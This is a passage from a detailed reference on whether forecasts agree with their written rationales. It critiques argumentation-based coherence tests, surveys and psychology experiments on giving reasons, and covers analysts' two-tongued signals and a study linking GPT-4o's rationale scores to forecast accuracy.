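If the starting score is b, the supporters' total is S and the attackers' total is A, the result is b + (1 − b)(S − A) when S is larger and b − b(A − S) when A is larger. If some arguments have supporters and attackers of their own, the calculation starts at the bottom of the graph and works up.

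In Gorur and colleagues' worked example, a small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote one argument for a claim about a future event and one against. It rated them 0.6 and 0.4. With only one argument on each side, the totals are also 0.6 and 0.4, and the difference is 0.2. The claim starts at 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The model's forecast for the claim was 40%.

The strength of 0.6 is above the first threshold of 0.5, so the forecast has to be above the second threshold. Whether 40% passes depends entirely on where that is:

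| Expected probability (second threshold) | Forecast of 40% | Forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Coherent | Coherent |
| 50% | Incoherent | Coherent |
| 80% | Incoherent | Incoherent |

If the threshold is 50%, as Gorur and colleagues set it here, the model's arguments weakly support the claim but its forecast goes against it. If the threshold is 20%, the same arguments and forecast are sensible, because the forecast is double the expected probability. The forecast would pass at a threshold of 39% and fail at 41%. Anyone who reports that a forecast is incoherent in this sense therefore has to report the second threshold too, and should choose it before seeing the forecasts.

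A pass at 20% means only that the arguments favour raising the event's probability, not that they present the event as likely. The check therefore matches the earlier definition of a direction mismatch only when the second threshold is 50%.

Nothing in the method justifies reading the strength of 0.6 as an implied forecast of 60%. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, devised the formula to score the options in a decision so that they can be compared. The coherence test uses only which side of the threshold the strength falls on. With both thresholds at the halfway point, a strength of 0.6 is equally compatible with forecasts of 51% and 99%, so the test can't detect a forecast that is on the right side but too high or too low for the arguments.

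The 0.5 cut-off for strength also has no empirical basis. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), a language model writes and rates arguments about a claim, and the system labels the claim true if the formula gives a strength above 0.5. The developers neither validated nor tuned this cut-off.

Someone who expects a probability of 20% might also use 0.2 as the starting score. In the case above, the strength would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the first threshold stayed at 0.5, the strength would be below it, and the forecast would have to be below 20% even though the arguments favour the claim. To avoid this, the first threshold should equal the starting score. The starting score then doesn't affect the verdict (unless it is exactly 0 or 1), because the strength is above it whenever the supporters' total is larger and below it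 whenever the attackers' total is larger.

### Repeated arguments and long lists

The multiplication in the first two steps treats arguments as if they were independent. Three supporters of strength 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, which is also the chance of at least one head in three tosses of a fair coin. That is reasonable for three separate reasons, but the formula gives the same total if all three repeat one fact:

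> Rationale: "Members voted 94% in favour of a strike. Support for a walkout is overwhelming. Hardly anyone in the union is against it. But the strike fund is nearly empty."

The first three sentences all rest on the ballot. If each gets a strength of 0.5 and the empty strike fund gets 0.8, the combined support is 0.875 against an attack of 0.8, and the strength of "there will be a strike" is about 0.54. If the ballot counts only once, the support is 0.5 and the strength of the claim is 0.35. With both thresholds at the halfway point, a forecast of 30% is incoherent in the first case and coherent in the second. Forecasters could therefore pass the test by repeating the same reason.

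Other formulas handle repetition differently. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, compares the product rule in DF-QuAD with two alternatives, one that adds up the strengths on each side and one that counts only the strongest argument. They give these totals for the strike:

| Rule | Three supporters of 0.5 | One attacker of 0.8 | Outcome favoured |
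|---|---|---|---|
| Product (DF-QuAD) | 0.875 | 0.8 | Strike |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.8 | Strike |
| Strongest only | 0.5 | 0.8 | No strike |

Counting only the strongest argument prevents a repeated reason from being counted more than once, but it also gives three independent reasons no more weight than one. No rule based only on the arguments' strengths can distinguish repeated reasons from independent ones, because that depends on the arguments' content.

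One remedy is to merge similar arguments before applying the formula. Gorur, Rago and Toni do this in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (2025) when they combine argument graphs from several language models. They merge two arguments if both support or attack the same thing and their similarity in meaning scores above a threshold. The merged argument gets either the average or the maximum of the original scores. This would reduce the three sentences about the ballot to one argument of strength 0.5, if they scored as similar enough. The method could fail to merge two differently worded arguments that rely on the same news report, or merge two that sound alike but rest on independent evidence.

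Long lists cause another problem, because as arguments accumulate on both sides, both totals approach 1 and the result drifts back to the starting score. With a starting score of 0.5, ten supporters of strength 0.5 combine to 0.999 and five attackers to 0.969, which gives a result of about 0.515. A single unopposed supporter gives 0.75. If one supporter has a strength of exactly 1, adding more supporters changes nothing. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) counts DF-QuAD among the two most popular formulas of its kind, but notes that only the other, the quadratic energy model, has "strict monotonicity", which roughly means that strengthening the case for a claim always raises its score.

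The choice of strengths matters even when no argument is repeated. The earlier forecaster's 75% matched her conclusion that the deadlock over pay outweighed three considerations against a strike. Under the 2025 scheme, each argument she accepts gets 0.5. The three arguments against a strike combine to 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the deadlock, so the strength is about 0.31 and her forecast fails at a threshold of 50%. When every vote carries the same weight and no argument has replies of its own, the formula favors the side with more arguments.

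If she could rate the deadlock at 0.9 and the other three at 0.3 each, the strength would be about 0.62 and the forecast would pass. A scorer who has to supply these ratings from the text must again judge how much weight she gave each argument, and can easily pick numbers that produce the expected answer. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) similarly found, in tests on debates and fact-checking, that the benefit of argument graphs depended on how people built and evaluated them. A scorer should therefore fix the strengths before seeing the forecast, merge repeated arguments, and report how many verdicts change under other plausible strengths.

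### A survey of 100 people

Gorur and colleagues also tested whether people share their notion of coherence. They recruited 100 participants online and showed each one four short debates about whether X would beat Y at tennis or whether Party A would beat Party B in an election. Each debate came with the votes and forecast of a fictitious forecaster. Only 46 participants passed all the attention checks, which left 184 judgements. Both thresholds were at the halfway point.

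| | Participant agreed with Alex's forecast | Participant did not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent by the formula | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| Incoherent by the formula | 76 | 52 | 128 |
| Total | 120 | 64 | 184 |

The formula's result matched the participants' judgement on 96 of the 184 forecasts, or 52%. Cohen's kappa works out at only about 0.15. Participants accepted 79% of the forecasts that passed the formula's test and 59% of those that failed it. Gorur and colleagues concluded that people are not naturally coherent in their judgements and that forecasting systems should filter out incoherent forecasts.

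The survey is weak evidence for that conclusion because it asked participants whether they agreed with Alex's prediction, not whether the prediction followed from Alex's votes. A participant who thought Alex had misjudged the arguments could reject a forecast that followed from those votes, and one who knew nothing about X or Y could accept 50% regardless of how Alex had voted.

The low number of coherent forecasts also results from the design. The survey software chose Alex's forecast at random, with equal chances of a figure below 50%, exactly 50% or above 50%. Only one of these can be coherent for any set of votes, so the formula was bound to accept about a third of the forecasts, and it accepted 30%. The paper's main statistical test compares the 76 forecasts that only the participants accepted with the 12 that only the formula accepted. The test shows convincingly that participants were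 more lenient than the formula, but it is strange to judge them against an acceptance rate that was set by the random choice of forecasts.

Participants' answers often differed from the formula's result, even when all the votes supported the same conclusion. In the simplest debates, Alex rejected the only supporting argument and accepted the only attacking one. The formula gives a strength of 0.125, so Alex should forecast below 50%. Participants' answers matched the formula's result in 20 of 46 cases in these debates and in 27 of 46 in the most complicated ones.

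Gorur and colleagues had expected simple debates to produce more agreement, and suggest that people think harder about complicated ones. They report statistically significant differences for all three kinds of complexity they tested, but the standard deviations in their table are about 0.25. They should be about 0.5, because each answer either matches or doesn't, and about half match; 0.25 is the variance. With the correct figure, the p-values rise from 0.009, 0.04 and 0.002 to roughly 0.12, 0.19 and 0.07, so none of the differences is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

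A better test would hide Alex's forecast, show participants the arguments and votes, and ask what probability Alex should give. Their answers would be implied forecasts, which researchers could compare directly with the formula's results.

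## When a forecast may rightly go against its listed reasons

A forecaster can list mostly reasons to expect an event and still be right to call it unlikely. One explanation is a low base rate that the forecaster used but did not write down. Take a forecast from early in another pay dispute:

> Rationale: "Drivers' pay has fallen behind inflation. The union's new leader promised a tougher line. The manager who settled the last two disputes has left. A rival firm has just given its drivers a large rise. On the other side, the company has opened its books to the union."  
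> Forecast of a strike: 40%

Four facts favour a strike and one counts against it, so a reader who counted them would expect a forecast well above 50%. A reader who used the DF-QuAD formula would too, because it gives a strength of 0.72 when the starting score and every argument are set to 0.5.

Suppose, however, that only 5% of such disputes lead to a strike. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far the five facts should move that figure. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Each fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is in disputes that end in a strike divided by how common it is in disputes that don't. Say each of the first four facts is twice as common in disputes that end in a strike, and open books are 0.8 times as common.

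| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of a strike | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| Pay behind inflation | 2 | 0.105 | 10% |
| New union leader | 2 | 0.211 | 17% |
| Manager has left | 2 | 0.421 | 30% |
| Rise at a rival firm | 2 | 0.842 | 46% |
| Open books | 0.8 | 0.674 | 40% |

The evidence makes a strike eight times as probable as before, but "no strike" is still more likely. This forecast would also pass a coherence threshold set at the expected probability of 5%.

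The result depends heavily on the base rate. Together the five facts multiply the odds by 12.8, which raises any base rate above about 7% to more than 50%. A base rate of 10% becomes 59%, so a forecast of 40% would be a direction mismatch. A reader can find the base rate implied by that forecast by dividing its odds (0.667) by 12.8, which gives odds of 0.052, or a base rate of about 5%. If the true frequency is nearer 20%, a low base rate does not explain the forecast.

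Like the DF-QuAD formula, this multiplication treats the facts as independent. If the union elected its new leader because pay had fallen behind, those two facts together may justify only one doubling, which would lower the answer to 25%.

A forecaster who leaves the base rate out of the written reasons may also have left it out of the forecast. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015), a dissertation on sports predictions, describes an earlier study in which people estimated how long their Christmas shopping or class assignments would take. Most reported thinking about their plans, and few about how long the same tasks had taken before. The forecaster should therefore be able to name a base rate and the past cases behind it.

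A base rate also cannot reconcile a low probability with an explicit conclusion that the event is likely. A forecaster who writes "a strike is more likely than not" is judging all the evidence, including the base rate.

### Knowledge, crowds and fine print

Forecasters sometimes know things they can't publish, such as a remark from a friend on the union's committee. They may also have an impression, formed over years of watching disputes, that they can't put into words. Either can justify a number that the written reasons don't support, but only if it is strong enough. The strength required is the odds of the forecast divided by the odds the text implies. If the reasons imply 80% (odds of 4) and the forecast is 20% (odds of 0.25), the missing information has to divide the odds by sixteen. A settlement that both sides have signed but not announced would be strong enough, but a feeling that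 the mood has improved would not. If the reasons imply 60% and the forecast is 45%, the factor is less than two, and an experienced forecaster's hunch might be enough.

Deference to other people is another good reason to depart from one's own arguments:

> Rationale: "I think the drivers will walk out, for the reasons I gave last week. The betting market has it at 15%, though, and I've moved most of the way there."  
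> Forecast: 25%

A market price combines the information of everyone who trades, so a forecaster with no special knowledge should often give it more weight than a private argument. For example, in Kelly's data on professional games, home teams whose betting odds implied a 55–60% chance of winning won 57.1% of the time. Not every market deserves this much weight. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) reanalysed a comparison between the two and found that a few readers' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's.

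Deference can only move a forecast towards the crowd. If the forecaster's own arguments imply 70% and the market is at 15%, then 25% is a reasonable compromise, but 5% is below both and needs another explanation. Readers also need to know that the forecaster deferred. Otherwise they might average the 25% with the market price as if the two were independent, which would count the market twice.

A forecaster who has read the resolution criteria closely may expect an event and still forecast "no". Suppose the strike question resolves "yes" only if a stoppage lasts at least 24 hours. The forecaster puts the chance of a walkout of any length at 80% but thinks only 40% of walkouts would last a full day. The right forecast is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, even if the written reasons only explain why the drivers will walk out. The reader can test this explanation by restating the conclusion in the exact terms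 of the criteria and asking for the probability of each condition.

Many rationales are also not meant to add up to the forecast. Someone who updates a forecast every week may write only about what has changed:

> Rationale: "Two more depots voted for action and the company cancelled Friday's meeting."  
> Forecast: 12%

Both items favour a strike. If last week's forecast was 6%, they are the reasons it doubled to 12%, and the reasons for the original 6% are in an older post. The reader should compare reasons like these with the change in the forecast, not with its level. They would contradict a drop from 20% to 12%.

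Sometimes a forecast seems to contradict its reasons only because of how the reader interprets them. In the intelligence comparison, people read reports and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. According to *Too soon to tell*, these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, which casts doubt on how far they reflected the reports. An easy safeguard is to add a second reader who has the opposite expectation.

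### Experiments on giving reasons

Forecasters may not know what produced their forecast. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, people work out what would plausibly have influenced them. Their answer is right only when the real influence was noticeable and plausible.

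In a well-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

In a study closer to forecasting, sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some first learned how one particular student had behaved. This information strongly affected their guesses about some experiments and had no effect on their guesses about others, but they reported relying on it moderately in every case. People can also credit a reason that did nothing. Among readers of a novel extract that included a passage about a messy crib, 86% said the passage had increased the emotional impact, but removing it made no detectable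 difference.

If forecasters are like these participants, a forecast can reflect something the forecaster didn't write down. This could be good evidence or something worthless, like the position of a product on a table, which was the hidden influence in the stocking study. Nisbett and Wilson chose many of their test cases because they expected people to be wrong about them, though they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

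*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study asked people what psychological causes led to their choice, not to observe the process of deciding. By that argument, a shopper could be wrong about the effect of position and still report accurately what went through their mind. Forecasters who write "I gave most weight to the ballot" are making the kind of causal claim that people in the study got wrong. The conclusion they reached is simpler to report, so the research does little to excuse a text that says "likely" beside a forecast of 20%.

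Writing down reasons may make a judgement worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about their choice of university subject (The MIT Press Reader, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*). The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed the jams and 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons can focus people on poor criteria, which they then use to choose.

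The students who analysed the jams gave ratings that agreed closely with their written reasons. A check for mismatches would have found no problem, although their ratings were further from the experts' than the other students' ratings were. If the same thing happens in forecasting, a forecaster who changes a good number to fit the written reasons will make it worse.

There are grounds to doubt that it does. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been describing faded memories. In an early version, a few students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but there were only five of these students. There is also no outcome against which to score a rating of taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that changing one's attitude after listing reasons is not in itself harmful, and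 that the new attitude might be better informed.

Halberstadt and Levine (1999) tested the idea on events with a clear result. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to predicting the US college basketball tournament, recounts the study. Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games of one round in the 1995 and 1996 tournaments. One group listed three reasons for each prediction, and the other relied on gut feeling. The group that gave reasons picked 65.2% of winners, and the other group picked 70.4%. Both would have done better by choosing the betting market's favourites, which won 78.1% of the games. Halberstadt and Levine offered one explanation, that listing reasons brings specific knowledge to mind and people then let it override the base rates.

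Later work has not supported the basketball result. In a 2023 master's thesis on sports forecasts, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy*, Langbehn tried to replicate the advantage of gut feeling and found no sign of it in five experiments. Experiments have also cast doubt on a related theory, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports several failed replications, and the MIT Press Reader describes an experiment with almost 400 people in which about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they made the decision.

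Small studies of accuracy are unreliable here because sport is so unpredictable. In Kelly's 724 games, the betting favourite won only 57.7% of the time. She therefore judged predictions by whether they backed the favourite, and estimated that detecting a difference in accuracy would take many thousands of predictions about hundreds of games, far more than two tournament rounds provide.

In Kelly's own nineteen experiments, with 10,895 participants, some people only picked the winner. Others also predicted details, such as the final score or each baseball team's number of hits, which is slightly different from listing reasons. On average, 65.5% of the first group backed the favourite, compared with 63.0% of those who predicted the score. If favourites win 57.7% of games, that difference lowers accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

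People's picks got worse when they first predicted details that seemed relevant. Those who had predicted the score gave less weight to the teams' win-loss records and to home advantage, which were much better guides. Thinking harder did not cause the problem. When Kelly offered four or five times the usual bonus for some games, people said they thought harder about them, but their picks were no worse. Predicting an irrelevant detail, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena, did not make picks worse either.

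A team's record already reflects the quality of its pitchers, so a forecaster who starts from the record and then raises the estimate for good pitching counts the pitchers twice. It is easy to make the same mistake in the strike forecast. If the 5% base rate came from this union's own history, a sentence about how militant the union is should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however persuasive it sounds. A forecaster who seems to ignore such a sentence may be right to do so.

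These experiments make it plausible that a forecast can be better than its listed reasons. They don't show how often that happens, because none of them compared forecasts that contradicted their reasons with forecasts that matched them.

### Analysts with two audiences

A person who gives two signals may want different readers to act on each. Stock analysts at banks and brokerages publish recommendations, from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and separately forecast companies' earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, used conflicts between the recommendations and the forecasts to work out why recommendations tend to be too positive.

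An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both the stock recommendation and the earnings forecast, but one with an incentive to mislead has reason to make the recommendation more optimistic than the forecast. Small investors tend to take recommendations literally, while large investors allow for analysts' habit of inflating them, so an undeserved "buy" attracts small investors without much harm to the analyst's standing with large ones. The company's managers also like a "buy", but they prefer a slightly low earnings forecast because they can then announce results that beat it. A glowing recommendation beside a cautious forecast is therefore the sign of a strategic analyst.

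Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked for this pattern in US data on 2,514 securities from 1994 to 2002. They compared analysts whose employer had underwritten the company's shares (handled their sale to investors) with analysts who had no such tie. Among the analysts with a tie, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative earnings forecasts. Among the others, the relationship was slightly positive but not statistically significant.

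That does not rule out distortion by analysts without a tie. A strategic analyst who likes a company may still issue a high forecast, so a positive relationship can hide some distortion. Malmendier and Shanthikumar therefore also measured the gap for each analyst. For one of their two measures, they calculated the recommendation that an analyst's earnings and growth forecasts imply, much as a scorer derives a forecast from a rationale, and compared it with the recommendation the analyst gave. Depending on the measure, 44% to 76% of analysts without a tie showed strong strategic distortion, and the same analysts tended to show it year after year. In the published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) add that the measure finds distortion that the usual signs of a conflict of interest miss.

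More recent evidence suggests that some clients hear a third version. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, found cases where analysts publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to them sold it. Those managers were more likely to vote for the same analysts in industry awards, and among recommended stocks, those the voting managers bought did better than those they sold. The evidence is indirect because nobody recorded the private conversations, but it is consistent with analysts trading information for votes.

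Forecasters face similar pressures whenever one audience scores the number and another reads the text, although a rationale differs from a recommendation. A consultant might enter an honest 20% in a tournament and write an alarming commentary for a client who sells strike insurance. The incentive explains the mismatch but doesn't excuse it, because the commentary still misleads the client. The number can be dishonest too, as when some of the analysts shaded their earnings forecasts to please managers.

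An incentive should push forecasts in the same direction across questions, whereas typing errors should push some up and others down. A reader might be able to tell the two apart by looking at a forecaster's last fifty forecasts, but not from a single one.

### Four questions about a mismatch

The reader should ask the forecaster for explanations that someone else can check. Nisbett and Wilson found that people readily produce plausible reasons after the fact, and there is evidence that language models can settle on an answer before they write their reasoning. Asking neutrally for the base rate is better than asking "Why is your number so low?", because the forecaster can tell from the second question what kind of answer would help.

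The strike forecast at the start of this reference put the chance at 20% beside the words "more likely than not". Four questions test it:

1. **What is the base rate, and which past cases does it come from?** The rationale already gives one: the union walked out the last three times it got this far. That is a tiny sample, but it favours a strike, so a low base rate doesn't explain the 20% unless the forecaster can name a larger and more relevant set of disputes.
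2. **What did the forecaster leave out?** "More likely than not" means odds above 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25, so the omission has to divide the odds by more than four. A court order that bans strikes until April would be enough. So might a market price, if it was at or below 20% when the forecaster entered the number.
3. **What exactly counts as "yes"?** If the chance of any strike is 60% and the criteria require a full-day stoppage, 20% is right only if about one strike in three would last that long.
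4. **Who reads the text, and who scores the number?** If a union newsletter printed the reasons and a tournament scored the forecast, the reader should look for the same gap in the forecaster's other work.

If none of the answers explains the gap, the reader should treat the mismatch as a fault, but should not yet assume that the error is in the number.

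## Whether mismatches predict error in human forecasts

Forecasts that agree with their written reasons tend to be more accurate. The best evidence comes from Karvetski and colleagues, who compared GPT-4o's scores for their sixty patterns with the accuracy of 55,463 forecasts from the ACE tournament. Agreement between forecast and rationale was the strongest predictor of accuracy among the patterns. But the link is weak for a single forecast, and because the study tested all the patterns together, it doesn't show how much a mismatch matters by itself.

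### Two measures of accuracy

A raw Brier score depends partly on how hard the question is, so Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of the eleven forecasts that other people had made just before it. They subtracted the forecast's Brier score from the median's, so a positive result means that the forecast was more accurate than the median.

Suppose the crowd's median for the bus strike was 60%, and the forecaster who argued for a strike entered 20%. If the drivers strike, the crowd scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.64, so the crowd's score minus the forecaster's is −0.48. If they don't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.04, a difference of +0.32. Across the tournament, the average difference was −0.04. Forecasters beat the crowd 43% of the time, tied with it 9% and did worse 48%.

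The other measure rates a forecaster over a whole season. For each day a question was open, it uses the Brier score of the person's latest forecast, or the median score of the other forecasters if the person had not yet entered one. For each question, Karvetski and colleagues averaged these daily scores and calculated how many standard deviations the person was above or below the average forecaster. They then averaged the results across questions. They analysed 1,770 season-long records, each covering at least ten questions with a usable rationale.

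Someone who types 95% instead of 5% and corrects it the next day loses heavily on the first measure, which counts only the first forecast, but hardly at all on the second, which covers the whole season. GPT-4o read only the first rationale on each question, so a link between mismatches and season-long accuracy is mostly evidence about the kind of forecaster who produces mismatches, and only weak evidence of how much each mismatch lowers accuracy.

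### The weight of agreement

To combine the patterns, Karvetski and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. Ten patterns, including "Forecaster Error", were too rare to include. LASSO kept 19 of the other 50 for predicting the accuracy of forecasts and 20 for predicting that of forecasters. These are some of the weights:

| Pattern | Forecasts | Forecasters |
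|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Timing (considers the time left) | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Extreme Confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation Bias | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification Bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |

A weight is the change in predicted accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation and the other scores stay the same. Weights are in Brier points for forecasts and in standard deviations of skill for forecasters. Alignment has the largest weight in both columns. An ordinary regression, which doesn't set any weights to zero, gave alignment similar weights of 0.025 and 0.054.

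The small weight of 0.023 could reflect a large effect in a few cases. GPT-4o found some alignment in nearly all the rationales, so the scores can't have varied much, and one standard deviation may be a small part of the scale from 0 to 2. If 90% of rationales scored 2 and the rest scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.3. A drop from 2 to 1 would then lower predicted accuracy by 0.077 Brier points, well above the average shortfall against the crowd. A rationale that loses points for alignment will often gain points for misalignment, which lowers predicted accuracy further.

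Karvetski and colleagues used the weights to give each rationale a single composite score, which they tested only on questions or forecasters they had not used to fit the weights. The composite correlated at .19 with the accuracy of forecasts and at .51 with the accuracy of forecasters, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy between forecasts and 26% between forecasters. Scores from older text-analysis software, which relies largely on word lists, correlated at only .06 and .39. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the rationales instead of GPT-4o, the correlations were .15 and .54.

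Luck keeps the figure for single forecasts low, because a forecaster who correctly puts an event at 10% will look badly wrong one time in ten, even with a good rationale. Averaging over many questions removes much of that luck.

The composite was much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. The lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average, and the third-lowest by 0.04. Above that, accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, accuracy also rose most steeply at the bottom, but it kept rising further up.

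Transcription errors may explain part of this pattern. Entering 95% when the correct probability is 5% adds 0.81 to the expected Brier score. If 1% of all forecasts contained an error this large, and all of them fell in the lowest group, they would make up 9% of that group and worsen its average by about 0.07, over half its shortfall. The same errors would worsen the average for the whole tournament by only 0.008. These figures are close to an upper limit for errors that GPT-4o could recognise, since it found them in fewer than 1% of rationales and many would be less severe.

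Karvetski and colleagues also fitted the composite's weights on one season, tested them on the next, and compared the composite with each forecaster's accuracy in the previous season. For single forecasts, the composite's correlation with accuracy averaged .16, slightly better than the .13 for previous accuracy. For judging forecasters overall, previous accuracy was clearly better, with a correlation of .70 compared with .55. The composite is therefore most useful for judging people with no track record.

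### Other explanations for the link

The weights come from a joint model, so the weight of one pattern depends on which others are present. "Extreme Confidence" covers forecasters who say that an event will or will not happen, and "Inevitable or Impossible" covers those who call it inevitable or impossible. These descriptions are nearly the same, yet for single forecasts one has a weight of −0.019 and the other 0.011. Neither number can be taken as the effect of sounding certain, and the 0.023 for alignment needs the same caution. The direction of the result is more reliable, because when each pattern was taken separately, alignment went with better accuracy on both measures and misalignment with worse.

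A more serious problem is that GPT-4o had access to the forecast when it scored the rationale. Someone who forecasts 20% when the crowd correctly forecasts 60% can expect to do worse than the crowd by 0.16 Brier points, whatever their rationale. If an unusual forecast makes GPT-4o more likely to report a mismatch, misalignment will predict error because it picks out unusual forecasts. The regression can't rule this out because it doesn't include the forecast or its distance from the crowd. A better test would score the rationales with the forecasts hidden, then compare matched and mismatched forecasts that were equally far from the crowd.

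Another result suggests that the alignment score measures more than alignment. In the last ACE season, forecasters on a separate platform rated how useful other people's rationales were without seeing the probabilities, so they couldn't have noticed a mismatch. Yet when Karvetski and colleagues used GPT-4o's scores to predict these ratings, alignment had a positive weight of 0.026. GPT-4o may give higher alignment scores to clear, well-argued rationales, or careful forecasters may both write better rationales and enter matching numbers. In either case, the alignment score's predictive power probably comes partly from general quality.

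The same ratings allow a comparison between the composite and human judgement. Karvetski and colleagues made it on 5,190 ACE rationales and again on a set from a 2025 study of team forecasting. The figures are correlations with accuracy:

| | ACE forecasts | ACE forecasters | 2025 forecasts | 2025 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | .23 | .50 | .16 | .46 |
| Human ratings | .07 | .40 | .19 | .33 |

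The ACE comparison is unfair to the human raters, because GPT-4o had the number as well as the text. The raters paid almost no attention to extreme confidence, which had the largest weight of any pattern in a regression on the accuracy of these forecasts. They also disagreed with each other a good deal, with an average kappa of .24. On single forecasts in 2025, human raters did slightly better than the composite.

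GPT-4o could not have known the outcomes of the 2025 questions, so memory can't explain the composite's success there. Instead of a probability, the 2025 forecasters gave a middle estimate for an uncertain quantity and a range with a 50% chance of containing the result. Karvetski and colleagues therefore redefined alignment to mean that the outcome favoured in the text matched the middle estimate and the certainty of the wording matched the width of the range. They kept the weights from ACE, and the correlations fell only slightly, from .19 to .16 for forecasts and from .51 to .46 for forecasters.

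That is good evidence for the composite, but it doesn't show that alignment transferred. Alignment is one of about twenty patterns in each composite, and the others might account for the correlations. The 42,809 rationales also covered only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have affected thousands of forecasts at once. Removing the two alignment patterns and measuring how far the correlations fell would show how much those patterns contribute.

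All of these results are correlations. A forecaster in a hurry might write a vague rationale, enter a careless number and skip the background reading. Correcting the resulting mismatch would not replace the missing research. There is some experimental evidence on what happens when rationales improve, because the organisers of ACE assigned some forecasters at random to training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group's rationales scored higher on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but not on alignment. The trained group was no more accurate (−0.12 compared with −0.13 on the season-long measure).

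Even if mismatches do predict error, the entered forecast may still be more accurate than the one its reasons imply. Suppose a group of forecasters enter 20% beside reasons that imply 70%, and the event happens 40% of the time. The entered forecasts have an expected score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 40%, but replacing them with 70% would worsen the score to 0.33. Karvetski and colleagues compared forecasts with the crowd and not with the forecasts that the rationales implied, so their results can't show whether the entered or the implied forecast is closer to the truth.

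### Earlier studies of wording

Before language models could score rationales, researchers mostly counted words. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 best and 500 worst forecasters in a sample from Good Judgment Open. The best wrote more, referred more to the past and used more uncertain language, and a program could tell the two groups apart from their writing about 70% of the time. The paper also compared forecasts by the same stock analyst, and there the more accurate forecasts came with less uncertain language. Good forecasters may express more doubt in general and still be right more often when they feel sure. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues) found that better forecasters used comparisons with past cases more (correlations of .18 and .32 in two sets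 of tournament data) and weighed conflicting considerations more (.20 and .28).

None of those measures compared the text of a rationale with the forecast itself. They would count the word "unlikely" the same way whether the forecast was 15% or 85%. In *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) successfully predicted which of 1,530 forecasts would be accurate. However, their model combined the wording of the rationales with the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings from their peers, so the result doesn't show how much the text contributed, or whether mismatches contributed at all.

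### An experiment at a London festival

Gorur and colleagues compared people's arguments with their forecasts. In June 2024, 169 visitors to the Great Exhibition Road Festival in London used ArguCast to debate and forecast three events, though many answered only one question. The researchers then removed every forecast that failed their coherence test and recalculated the average.

They judged the result by whether the average moved closer to an outside forecast, which came from the betting exchange Betfair for the first two questions and from Metaculus for the third. They also tried two settings for the test's second threshold, the probability that a forecast must be above or below to fit the arguments. One was 50% and the other was the outside forecast itself. The table gives the average forecasts, with the number of people in brackets:

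| Question | Outside forecast | Everyone | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to win Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour to win a "50% majority" | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia to become the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

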